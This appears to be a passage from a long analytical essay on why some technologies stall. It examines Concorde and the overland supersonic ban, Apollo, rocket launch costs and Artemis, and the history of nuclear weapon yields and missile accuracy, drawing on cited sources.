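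British Airways eventually made money from its few Concordes. In 1984 it took over the costs that the government had been covering, and it raised fares to what business travellers were willing to pay. Its profits show that some people valued the time saved at more than the cost of running the aircraft, but not that anyone could have recovered the cost of developing it. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people, and after a short return to service Concorde made its last passenger flights in 2003. Blick attributes its retirement mainly to economics.

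### A cost limit or a ban

Airliners may have stopped getting faster because more speed cost more than customers would pay. Another explanation is that the ban on supersonic flight over land closed the best routes, which removed the reason to build a better supersonic aircraft.

The argument that the ban held back aircraft speed is stronger than the fuel figures suggest. The route from New York to Los Angeles is almost entirely over land, as are many of the world's busiest routes. If those routes had been open to supersonic aircraft, airlines might have ordered hundreds, which would have spread the development cost and paid for improvements. Concorde's makers had already designed a quieter, longer-range version, which was to start with the seventeenth production aircraft, but they built only sixteen. The rule also gave manufacturers little reason to work on a quieter boom, because it restricted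 speed instead of noise and would have prohibited even a quiet supersonic aircraft. *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, calls the ban an unnecessary barrier.

However, a supersonic aircraft burns several times as much fuel per seat as a subsonic one, whether it flies over land or ocean. The ban on overland supersonic flight limited how many people could use such an aircraft but barely changed the cost per passenger.

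The Soviet Union provides a partial test, because it had long overland routes and a government willing to pay. Its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, flew before Concorde. Aeroflot began carrying passengers on it between Moscow and Alma-Ata, about 2,000 miles apart, in November 1977. The airline ended the service after seven months and 55 flights, when a newer version of the plane crashed on a test flight. The Tu-144 was noisy and unreliable and burned even more fuel than Concorde, so its failure may be better evidence of a poor design than of the prospects for supersonic travel in general.

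A later American project is better evidence because the ban did not affect it. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, just below the legal limit. Airlines wanted lower fuel bills instead, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped the idea in favour of what became the 787. The 787 flies about as fast as earlier airliners and burns about 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it replaced. The slump in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 had made airlines unusually careful with money, but no manufacturer has revived the idea in the two decades since.

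For ordinary passengers, then, the cost limit explains most of the stall. Offsetting a fourfold difference in fuel use would have taken a large, permanent subsidy. The cause is less clear in the premium market. A business-class seat takes up perhaps three times as much cabin space as an economy seat, so its share of a 747's fuel from London to New York is about 400 kilograms, not far below Concorde's 580. A supersonic airliner competing only for business-class passengers would have a much smaller cost disadvantage, so the loss of overland routes could have been decisive.

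### Lifting the ban

On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) reports that the agency issued its proposal on July 2, 2026, about seven months late. The public had until August 17 to comment. The FAA had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so supersonic flight over American land still requires a special authorisation, which the agency grants only for research and testing.

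The proposal would replace the limit on speed with a limit on noise. An operator could fly supersonically if the pressure from its boom never exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. Concorde's boom was around 2 pounds per square foot. Operators would probably meet the new limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on the fact that sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves bend upwards as they descend into the warmer air below, and they turn back before reaching the ground. Without wind, the highest Mach number at which this works is about

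√(ground temperature ÷ temperature at cruising height) = √(288 ÷ 217) = 1.15

with temperatures in kelvin. Wind and hot ground can raise the figure, and Blick reports that the American company Boom Supersonic expects its planned airliner to reach Mach 1.3 in this way. Even then, the aircraft's speed over the ground has to stay close to the speed of sound at ground level, about 760 miles per hour. At that speed the cruise from New York to Los Angeles would take about an hour and ten minutes less than it does today. At Mach 1.7, the speed Boom plans for flights over the sea, it would take more than two hours less. Wave drag is also severe just above Mach 1, so the aircraft would pay much of the fuel penalty of supersonic flight for about half of the benefit.

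The proposal is therefore a limited test of whether the ban held the industry back. It also leaves take-off and landing noise to a later rule, and the FAA does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification of a new aircraft because of this rule alone. The president's order requires final noise standards by June 2027. The United Nations' aviation body does not expect to finish its international standard for quiet booms before 2031.

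Boom has at least shown that Mach cutoff works. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and on February 10 it flew supersonically without an audible boom on the ground. The flights took place under a special authorisation, almost four months before the order, so the ban did not prevent the demonstration, though it may have discouraged people from funding one sooner.

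NASA is trying a different solution. Its X-59 has a long, thin shape that should keep the shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on June 5, 2026, according to NASA (2026). A week later it reached its target speed of Mach 1.4 and its target altitude of 55,000 feet, as Cameron (2026) reported in *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*.

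Nobody yet knows whether NASA's supersonic X-59 is quiet. A chase plane accompanied each of its first 25 flights, and the chase plane's own booms drowned out any sound from the X-59, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*. NASA took ownership of the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on November 18 (D'Urso, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*). NASA will next measure the sound, then fly the aircraft over American towns to find out what residents think of it. Even a good result would not open the country to such aircraft under the current proposal, because the FAA wants more research before it permits any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot.

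The expected end of the ban has so far brought few airlines and engine makers into the market, which suggests that the ban was not the main obstacle. Boom's airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at business-class fares. The company has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American and Japan Airlines, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). It had the same number in 2022, three years before the president's order. The airlines placed those orders while the ban seemed secure, presumably for ocean routes.

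Boom has had more trouble getting an engine than getting orders. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney were not interested, so Boom decided to design its own. It first fired the engine's core on November 21, 2026, on the second attempt. The core contains the compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine that drives the compressor. Boom expects to test a complete engine in mid-2027, and certification for passenger flights would come after that.

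Boom intends to pay for its Overture airliner partly by selling a version of the engine as a power generator for AI data centres, which will use the engine before the airliner does. A customer that had ordered 29 generators for $1.25 billion withdrew in September. Overture was due in 2029, but the head of United said in October that it would not meet that date, and Boom's founder conceded that it might be a year or two late. Experts cited by Blick think it could be delayed until well into the 2030s.

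Eighteen months is a short time to judge a policy change in an industry that takes a decade to develop an aircraft, and the policy has not yet taken effect. The engine makers' refusals are more informative, although they date from before the order. These companies knew the technology and could have sold engines for flights over the sea, but they evidently thought the market was too small. A rush of new orders after the final rule would be good evidence that they were wrong and that the ban had mattered a great deal. If the order book is still at 130 several years later, the cost limit will look like the better explanation, even for business travellers.

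### Would computing level off too?

In a 2014 talk to designers, published on his website as Idle Words' *Web Design*, the San Francisco programmer Maciej Cegłowski used aviation to predict the future of computing. According to Boing Boing's summary, *After a rush, aviation stopped "progressing"* (2015), faster airliners failed because they weren't worth paying for when much cheaper aircraft could make the same trip in somewhat more time. Cegłowski thought that computers were reaching the same point, because people were choosing convenience over speed as they moved from desktops to laptops, phones and watches. Engineers could build far faster computers, but few people would have a use for them. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like the internet of 2014.

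His explanation of aviation holds up well. It is a version of the cost limit that emphasizes benefits, and the Sonic Cruiser fits it closely. He was also partly right about personal computers. Many people now keep a phone or laptop longer than they did in 2014 because a new one does little that the old one could not.

The forecast has held up poorly for computing as a whole. AI systems have improved quickly since 2024 and have created demand for far more computation than web pages and office software required. New Atlas reports that data centre operators are seeking electricity from any available source and that there are not enough gas turbines to supply them, so Boom expected to find buyers for its generators.

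Cegłowski judged whether computers were good enough by what people were doing with them in 2014. But a computer that is fast enough for email may be far too slow for a use nobody has thought of yet. An airliner has mostly one use, and extra speed can save a passenger at most the length of the flight. The value of computation has no such obvious limit, so a new use can make an industry that seems to have satisfied its customers grow quickly again. He may still be right about the eventual outcome, since 2060 is a long way off, but the halt he thought was already beginning did not happen.

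## Human spaceflight and the cost of launch

Apollo was the American programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Unlike Concorde, it had no market for tickets in the 1960s, so its pace depended on how much the government wanted to go.

### Why Apollo went so fast

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Yuri Gagarin of the Soviet Union had become the first person in space the month before, and no American had yet orbited the Earth. In *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (MIT Technology Review, 2012), Jason Pontin describes how the deadline upset NASA's plan to put people in orbit, then build a space station, and only then fly to the Moon. Kennedy's decision changed the order of these steps as well as their dates, and the first American space station came after the last Moon landing.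 This change in order needs explaining if technologies arrive in a fixed sequence.

Kennedy mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. At a November 1962 meeting about extra money for NASA, he told its head, James Webb, that the agency should tie everything it did to reaching the Moon before the Russians. Otherwise, he said, the country should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space" (transcribed in Foresight Institute's *JFK pushed lunar landing but was not that interested in space*). By September 1963 he had doubts about the cost. In a recording described by the JFK Library (2011), he told Webb that the programme would look like a stunt unless it had a military use.

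Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at roughly 4.4 percent in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Based on figures in The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget*, the agency's 2026 budget of $24.4 billion is 0.36 percent of federal spending, about a twelfth of its 1966 share.

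Voters did not demand the Apollo programme. A Gallup poll after Kennedy's speech found 33 percent in favour of paying for a Moon landing and 58 percent against, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects surveys showing that throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only once, in July 1969, the month of the first landing. That majority was 53 percent, and it had disappeared by April 1970.

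The public had never been keen on Apollo, and politicians had paid for it anyway, so it is hard to blame its end on a loss of public interest. Launius concludes that they paid for Cold War reasons, and the first landing removed the most urgent of these.

### The end of Apollo

NASA's spending began to fall three years before anyone walked on the Moon. In 1968 the agency stopped ordering new Saturn Vs, the rockets that carried the astronauts there.

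In September 1969 a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a plan that included a space station, a base on the Moon and a landing on Mars as early as the 1980s. President Nixon declined to commit to the lunar base or to Mars, and said in March 1970 that space would have to compete with other national priorities. The only large new project he approved was the Space Shuttle, in 1972. By then NASA had cancelled the last three planned Moon landings, Apollo 18, 19 and 20.

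These cancellations are unusually clear evidence that priorities, rather than technical limits, ended the flights. NASA had already built fifteen Saturn V rockets and launched only thirteen. Fear of an accident also played a part after an explosion nearly killed the Apollo 13 crew in April 1970, but NASA fixed the fault and landed on the Moon four more times.

Nixon might have had a better reason to continue if Apollo had made the whole economy more productive. NASA gave many contracts to places already good at the relevant technology, so Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, looked for growth that the space race had caused. They used declassified CIA documents about Soviet space technology to identify the industries that mattered for space, then found the American counties that had specialised in those industries before the race began. The list of industries was based on Soviet capabilities,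 so it did not depend on NASA's choice of contractors.

Space-related manufacturing in those places gained output, jobs and capital. However, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, which interviewed the two economists, the spending did not lead to lasting productivity gains. The published version of *Moonshot* calls the economic effects "only modest", although a 2023 draft had called them "meaningful". The study covers manufacturing up to 1992, and because it compares places, it misses benefits that reached every county equally, such as better weather forecasts. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that the government gave up a programme that was paying for itself.

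Pontin thinks that Apollo cannot serve as a model for later projects. He argues that a society can solve a large problem with technology only if leaders and the public care about it, institutions support the solution, the problem really is a technical one, and people understand it. Apollo met all four conditions, but in 2012 he saw nothing like the Cold War to make politicians care as much again. He thought NASA broadly knew how to send people to Mars and could do it in the 2030s with enough money, but would not get the money because people had more useful things to do on Earth.

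His conditions are sensible, though he was too pessimistic about how often societies can meet them. He used renewable energy as an example of institutions failing, and expected no competitive alternatives to fossil fuels soon without new treaties or American policy. But solar power became competitive within about a decade, largely because Germany, China and other countries bought so much of it.

### The rocket equation

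Space travel also faces a physical constraint that no budget can remove. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and the fuel it has not yet burned is part of the load it has to accelerate. The result is

Δv = v · ln(m0/m1)

Δv is the change in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, m0 is the rocket's mass at the start, and m1 is its mass after it has burned its fuel.

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second. Orbital speed accounts for about 7.8 of this, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way up. Hydrogen and oxygen, the most energetic propellants in regular use, give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. A rocket with a single stage must therefore weigh

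m0/m1 = e^(9.4/4.4) = 8.5

times as much at launch as on arrival. Propellant makes up 88 percent of the launch mass, which leaves 12 percent for the tanks, the engines and the cargo together.

A small change in the weight of the structure can then determine whether a rocket reaches orbit. If tanks and engines make up 10 percent of the rocket's mass without cargo, the cargo can be about 2 percent of the launch mass. If they make up 12 percent, the rocket cannot reach orbit even when it carries no cargo. Engineers avoid this problem by dropping empty tanks on the way. With two stages that each supply half of the speed, the cargo can be 7 percent of the launch mass with the lighter structure and more than 6 percent with the heavier one.

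Bringing a rocket back is also difficult because wings, heat shields and landing fuel all add to m1. The equation limits a rocket's mass but doesn't determine what a launch costs. Putting a kilogram into orbit takes about as much energy as a dollar's worth of electricity, and the propellant for a modern rocket accounts for less than 1 percent of the launch price. Most of the money goes on building the rocket and paying the people who prepare it.

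Engineers can also try to make the exhaust faster. Between 1955 and 1973 the United States spent about $1.4 billion on a nuclear rocket, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and expels it at roughly 8.2 kilometres per second. For a journey that needs another 8 kilometres per second after reaching orbit, a ship must weigh 6.2 times as much at departure as at the end if it uses a hydrogen and oxygen engine, but only 2.7 times as much if it uses the nuclear engine.

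The nuclear rocket programme tested its reactors in the Nevada desert, and in 1969 a complete engine started 28 times. Some technical risk remained, because hot hydrogen still damaged the reactor fuel and nobody had tried the engine in space. The government ended the work in 1973 mainly because the engine, designed for journeys such as the Mars mission Nixon had turned down, no longer had a purpose. In 2025 the American military's research agency cancelled a planned test flight of a later nuclear engine, partly because cheaper launches had made saving propellant less valuable.

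### What a launch costs

Published figures for the cost of reaching orbit often measure different things. The figures below are in 2025 dollars, adjusted for consumer price inflation, and are for a rocket carrying its maximum payload to low Earth orbit.

| Rocket | Dollars per kilogram | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V, about 1970 | 11,000–13,000 | NASA's cost for one more launch, without development |
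| Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | 80,000 | Cost of the whole programme divided by its flights |
| Proton (Russia), 2000 | 8,000 | Price to customers |
| Falcon 9, 2024 | 4,000 | Price to customers when SpaceX recovers the booster |

The Saturn V figure comes from NASA's cost of about $185 million per launch at the time. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in *Nature* in 2011 that each Shuttle flight had cost about $1.5 billion. The consultancy Futron estimated the Proton price, and SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million in 2024.

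Cost estimates can differ several times over depending on whether they include development. NASA used to say that a Shuttle mission cost $450 million, which would lower the figure to about $23,000 per kilogram. The choice of inflation index also matters. The Planetary Society multiplies Apollo's costs by about 12 to convert them to 2025 dollars, while consumer prices have risen about eightfold since 1970.

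The price of a launch also differs from what it costs the provider. SpaceX staff said in 2020 that launching a Falcon 9 with a used booster cost the company between $15 million and $28 million, or $900 to $1,600 per kilogram. If that is right, most of the price is now profit or goes toward other expenses. The Proton was cheap partly because Russian wages were very low after the Soviet Union collapsed.

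The overall pattern holds despite these problems. NASA engineer Harry Jones calculated in 2018 that launches had cost $18,500 per kilogram on average from 1970 to 2000, with no lasting decline. Prices then fell to between a fifth and a quarter of that within about fifteen years. The rocket equation was the same throughout, so it cannot explain either the plateau or the fall.

### Why launches became cheaper

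For decades NASA and the American military bought most of their rockets through contracts that repaid the manufacturer's costs and added a fee. Such contracts give a company little reason to cut costs. In 2006 NASA instead offered companies, including SpaceX, fixed payments for reaching agreed stages in developing a cargo service to the International Space Station. NASA later estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's traditional way would have cost almost $4 billion. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on it, plus $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket.

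NASA's new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), is a good comparison because its engineers had the same science and computers. Its makers work largely under the older kind of contract and reuse designs from the Shuttle. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four rockets would cost $2.2 billion, not counting development. That is about $23,000 per kilogram, more than the Saturn V cost half a century earlier. NASA (2026) reported in October that its own staff had redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part for about a tenth of an outside supplier's estimate, which also suggests that suppliers' prices had risen well above what the work required.

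Contracts cannot be the whole explanation. Europe's Arianespace sold launches to commercial customers at fixed prices from the 1980s without a comparable fall in cost. It had another problem, which it shared with the Shuttle. A launch site and its staff cost nearly the same however often they are used, so

average cost per flight = extra cost of one flight + yearly fixed cost ÷ flights per year

Suppose the fixed cost is $3 billion a year and each flight adds $100 million. Each flight then costs $700 million at five flights a year and $160 million at fifty. The Shuttle's planners had counted on about fifty flights a year, at $10.5 million each in 1971 dollars, or roughly $80 million today. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. Its heat shield and engines needed so much work between flights that it could not fly more often, and few customers wanted a flight at the resulting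 price.

SpaceX escaped this trap by becoming its own largest customer. It launched the Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025, mostly to carry satellites for its Starlink internet service. Frequent flights spread the fixed costs over more launches and let the company cut costs as it gained experience. Starlink would have made little sense at the launch prices of 2000, so this demand could appear only after somebody had built a cheaper rocket.

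Better technology contributed less than one might expect. The Falcon 9's engines burn kerosene, and even the version used in space has an exhaust speed of about 3.4 kilometres per second, below the 4.1 of the hydrogen engines on the Saturn V's upper stages. Modern computers and satellite navigation make it easier to land a booster on a ship, but an experimental American rocket, the DC-X, was already taking off and landing upright in 1993.

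NASA followed the DC-X with the more ambitious X-33, a test vehicle for a spaceship that would reach orbit in one stage. The agency and Lockheed Martin spent well over $1 billion before NASA cancelled it in 2001. A lightweight hydrogen tank had failed in a test, and the rocket equation leaves a single-stage craft almost no margin for a heavier tank. NASA was willing to pay for a reusable rocket in the 1990s, but it chose a design that its engineers did not know how to build.

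Reusing boosters explains little of the fall in launch prices. SpaceX was advertising launches for about $60 million before it first flew a used booster in 2017, and its price has since risen, though by less than inflation. Reuse has mostly let the company fly more often and earn more from each flight. No competitor has been cheap enough to force it to pass on the savings.

The remaining explanation is the founder, Elon Musk, who started SpaceX in 2002 because he wanted people to settle on Mars, and who was willing to lose his own money on it. The company's first three launches failed, and an investor who cared only about profit might well have given up. The fourth succeeded in September 2008, and three months later NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to supply the space station. However, other rich founders had similar ambitions. Andrew Beal, a banker, closed his rocket company in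 2000, complaining that NASA planned to subsidise his rivals. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin the same year, and it first reached orbit in 2025.

This evidence suggests that launch costs stayed high mainly because of how governments bought rockets and how few they bought. A much cheaper expendable rocket was probably possible by the 1980s, though a reusable booster may have had to wait until the 1990s. Either would have needed a customer prepared to pay for development and then order dozens of launches, and no government had enough cargo to justify that.

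Cheap launches alone would not have kept Apollo going. According to The Planetary Society, rockets accounted for $118 billion of the program's $309 billion cost, so even free rockets would have left more than 60 percent of the bill.

### The return to the Moon

American presidents tried twice to revive the plans Nixon had turned down. In 1989 George H. W. Bush proposed a lunar base and a flight to Mars, but Congress would not pay for a programme that might cost $500 billion. In 2004 George W. Bush announced a programme to return to the Moon, which his successor cancelled in 2010 after it had fallen behind schedule and run short of money. The current programme, Artemis, dates from 2017 and uses a capsule, Orion, that NASA began developing for the 2004 programme.

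In April 2026 the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon and back, the first people to go there since 1972. The flight lasted ten days, and they travelled farther from Earth than anyone had before, but they did not land. NASA had intended to land on the next mission, Artemis III, but in February its head, Jared Isaacman, changed that mission to a test in Earth orbit, which NASA now plans for 2027. It plans to land on the Moon with Artemis IV in 2028.

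Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost of reaching a first landing at about $290 billion for Apollo and $105 billion for Artemis, in 2025 dollars. Artemis's average annual funding over that period is less than a third of Apollo's, so its slow progress is roughly what one would expect from its budget. Apollo first sent astronauts around the Moon seven and a half years after Kennedy's speech. Artemis took a little over eight years from 2017 to do the same, or about twenty from the start of work on Orion.

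Landers and spacesuits are now delaying the Moon landing, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). In 2021 NASA hired SpaceX to build a lander based on Starship, SpaceX's giant new rocket, for launch in 2024. Congress did not at first provide enough money for a second company, so Blue Origin did not get a contract until 2023. Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general expects the agency to have spent $18.3 billion on the two landers by 2030. That would be less than the $23.4 billion, in 2019 dollars, that CBS News gives for Apollo's single lander, but neither new lander is finished.

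Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, after 13 suborbital flights (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). On the next flight, in November, the upper stage released 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower's arms caught it. The booster missed its planned catch and ended up in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has recovered both parts of the rocket, but never on the same flight, and has not yet reflown an upper stage.

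Musk hopes eventually to launch a Starship for less than $10 million. If it carried 100 tonnes, that would be under $100 per kilogram. A more useful figure is the $90 million price that the space company Voyager has disclosed for launching a space station on Starship in 2029, or about $900 per kilogram for a full load. But SpaceX does not yet provide this service, and the Shuttle's history is a good reason to wait for Starship's actual costs.

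To reach the Moon, Starship must also refuel in orbit, because getting to orbit uses almost all its propellant. SpaceX has not demonstrated this, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Blue Origin's lander also depends on transferring very cold propellants in space. In this case at least, a lack of knowledge as well as money is holding the programme back.

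Rivalry has returned as a motive for human spaceflight since 2012, when Pontin saw no rival like China. China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030, launching the lander and crew on separate Long March 10 rockets, according to its designers at a symposium covered by Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026). They intend first to test the spacecraft near the Earth and fly the lander without a crew. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate's spending bill, justifies $24.9 billion for NASA partly by the need to beat China to the Moon.

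This rivalry has not produced a budget anything like Apollo's. The White House proposed cutting NASA's budget to $18.8 billion for 2027, and Congress had not agreed on a figure by mid-November, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026). A separate 2025 law did give the agency about $10 billion extra, most of it for Moon and Mars projects.

Artemis II is the best evidence so far that the 53 years in which nobody left low Earth orbit were a choice. NASA sent people back to the Moon with less than a tenth of the budget share it had in 1966, so neither physics nor an impossible cost had prevented a return. Money could not quickly undo the consequences of that choice, because the companies that built Apollo's lander and rockets had long since closed their production lines, and their successors have spent years developing replacements.

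It is less certain that people could land on Mars. Pontin thought they could do so in the 2030s, but he acknowledged that NASA did not know whether it could protect a crew from cosmic rays or how to land them safely. No government has paid for a serious attempt to answer these questions.

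## Nuclear weapons: explosive yield, accuracy and test bans

Human spaceflight slowed when governments stopped paying for it. Nuclear weapons kept their funding throughout the Cold War, yet nobody has beaten the 1961 record for explosive yield. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the equivalent weight of TNT. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million.

| Year | Explosion | Yield (megatons) |
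|---|---|---|
| 1945 | American bomb dropped on Nagasaki | 0.02 |
| 1952 | First American test of a hydrogen bomb | 10 |
| 1954 | American test, Castle Bravo | 15 |
| 1961 | Soviet test, Tsar Bomba | 50 |

The record yield of a nuclear weapon rose 2,500-fold in 16 years, based on figures in *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of the largest bombs. Most of the rise came from the switch from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs, which also use fusion. Soviet physicists had designed the Tsar Bomba for 100 megatons, but Andrei Sakharov, who ran the project, halved its yield for the test because he was worried about deaths from fallout.

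Deployed bombs were smaller, and their yields fell over time. The largest the United States ever deployed had a yield of about 25 megatons, while the largest in its arsenal in 2021 had a yield of 1.2 megatons. According to official figures, the number of American warheads rose from about 18,600 in 1960 to about 31,300 in 1967, but their total yield fell by more than a third. The average yield per warhead therefore fell from 1.1 megatons to 0.4.

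### Bombs that nobody used or tested

Governments considered far larger bombs than the Tsar Bomba. In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller told an American advisory committee that his laboratory at Livermore, in California, was working on weapons of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons. The committee was shocked, and one member said that the 10,000-megaton weapon would contaminate the Earth. Livermore worked on the smaller weapon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never happened.

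In 1957 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked President Eisenhower whether such a weapon was necessary or moral. Officials studied the question and advised against it, mainly because they expected bad publicity. Eisenhower then limited the total yield of the 1958 test series to 15 megatons, which ruled out a full test of the bomb. The air force also considered a 1,000-megaton bomb. Its staff thought one might be feasible but undesirable, because lethal radioactivity could drift beyond the enemy's borders and even a test might be impractical.

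The Soviet Union built a bomb of 20 to 30 megatons in 1956. Officials postponed the test because nobody could predict the effects well enough, and two years later the government decided to dismantle the bomb.

Shortly before the Tsar Bomba test, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy that the United States could have a bomb of 50 or 100 megatons within six months to a year if it gave the work the highest priority. Doing so would have delayed other weapons. So neither a lack of knowledge nor any known physical limit kept yields from rising above 50 megatons.

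There may be a practical limit on yield for a given weight, which analysts often put at about 6 kilotons per kilogram. The best American bombs came fairly close to that around 1960. But like the early limits on lithography, the figure may reflect the engineering of its time. Wellerstein reports that in 1962 Livermore tested a new concept that promised high yields at a lower weight, and that the American government still keeps the details secret.

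### Why larger bombs were of little use

Blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield, Y. The damaged area grows with the square of that distance:

damaged area = constant × Y^(2/3)

A 10-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to 9.4 miles, an area of about 280 square miles. A 100-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to 20.3 miles, an area of about 1,300 square miles. The larger bomb damages 4.6 times the area but weighs roughly ten times as much. Ten 10-megaton bombs, which weigh about the same in total, could damage 2,800 square miles. This comparison slightly understates the damage from large bombs, because heat damage grows faster with yield than blast damage does, but it explains why military planners preferred to carry several smaller ones.

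Weight was a serious problem. The Tsar Bomba weighed 60,000 pounds and hung beneath its aircraft. Missiles could carry much less, and by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were each putting several warheads on one missile and aiming them at different targets.

Larger bombs also had few suitable targets, since few cities cover 1,300 square miles. In early 1962 a scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, told colleagues that the military would like a few very large bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons". Deep bunkers were the main exception. The Defense Department said publicly that it had little interest in giant bombs, but privately it thought they were much better than smaller ones against bunkers.

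### What the 1963 treaty changed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, but only at fairly low yields, because the fireball has to stay below the surface. A 50-megaton fireball has a radius of about 3 miles, and the deepest mine in the world goes down 2.5 miles. Wellerstein therefore describes the decision as a choice between the treaty and the superbombs.

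The choice was real, because without the treaty the air force might well have got a bomb of 50 megatons or more. In March 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, formally asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. Later that year he defended the treaty before Congress and said that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons.

But the treaty cannot explain most of the fall in yields. The total yield of the American arsenal peaked in 1960, three years before the treaty. The treaty also did not ban building a large bomb without testing it. The Atomic Energy Commission had assured the air force that it could develop a 50-megaton bomb that way, and the government still did not order one.

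Neither France nor China signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and their largest explosions were about 2.6 and 4 megatons. Both had smaller programmes than the superpowers, so they may have lacked the money for anything larger. Still, China was legally free to test larger weapons and apparently saw no reason to.

A lack of benefit therefore best explains why large bombs disappeared from arsenals. A similar cost limit ended interest in faster airliners, although the customers for bombs were armed forces with enormous budgets. The treaty probably matters more for the yield record, since it removed the opportunity to test a larger bomb. For about a decade, the United States kept equipment ready to test a very large bomb in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. In 1976 Sandia gave the special transporter to NASA, which used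 it to test parachutes for the Space Shuttle.

### From yield to accuracy

From the 1960s both superpowers protected their missiles in silos of reinforced concrete. A warhead can destroy a silo only by exploding close to it, so accuracy became more important. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, the chance that it succeeds is

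P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Because R grows with the cube root of the yield, the exponent is proportional to

Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

If R equals the CEP, the chance of success is 50 percent. Halving the CEP quadruples the exponent and raises the chance to 94 percent. Getting the same result from a more powerful warhead takes eight times the yield, because Y^(2/3) has to quadruple.

Two American missiles show how much difference this made. The figures for accuracy are rough published estimates.

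| | Titan II (1963) | MX (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per warhead | 9 megatons | 0.3 megatons |
| CEP | 1.2 km | 0.1 km |
| Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP² | 3 | 45 |

An MX warhead had a thirtieth of the Titan warhead's yield but scored about 15 times as high. By the same formula, a warhead as inaccurate as the Titan's would have needed a yield of about 500 megatons to match it. Nuclear weapons had become far more effective against the targets that planners now cared about most, although someone who followed only yield would have concluded that they had stalled and gone backwards.

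### Was accuracy inevitable?

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, the sociologist MacKenzie argues that institutions produced more accurate missiles because they wanted them, under political pressures that could have been different. The formula makes the move to accuracy look like the obvious next step, but he thinks it is wrong to see accuracy as a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

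Expectations also affected missile accuracy. Some people considered very accurate missiles dangerous, because a country that can destroy its enemy's silos may be tempted to strike first. According to MacKenzie's later essay collection, *Knowing Machines*, many of them assumed that accuracy would improve anyway and that no arms control agreement could stop it, so they did not oppose the work. Their failure to object made the improvement easier.

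MacKenzie found a similar pattern in supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years, and used that figure to decide how fast their next machine had to be. The designer of the ETA 10 aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. An expert told him that chips would probably be about four times as fast, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors together. The forecast made designers more ambitious, but it also gave them a reason to avoid the risk and expense of going even faster.

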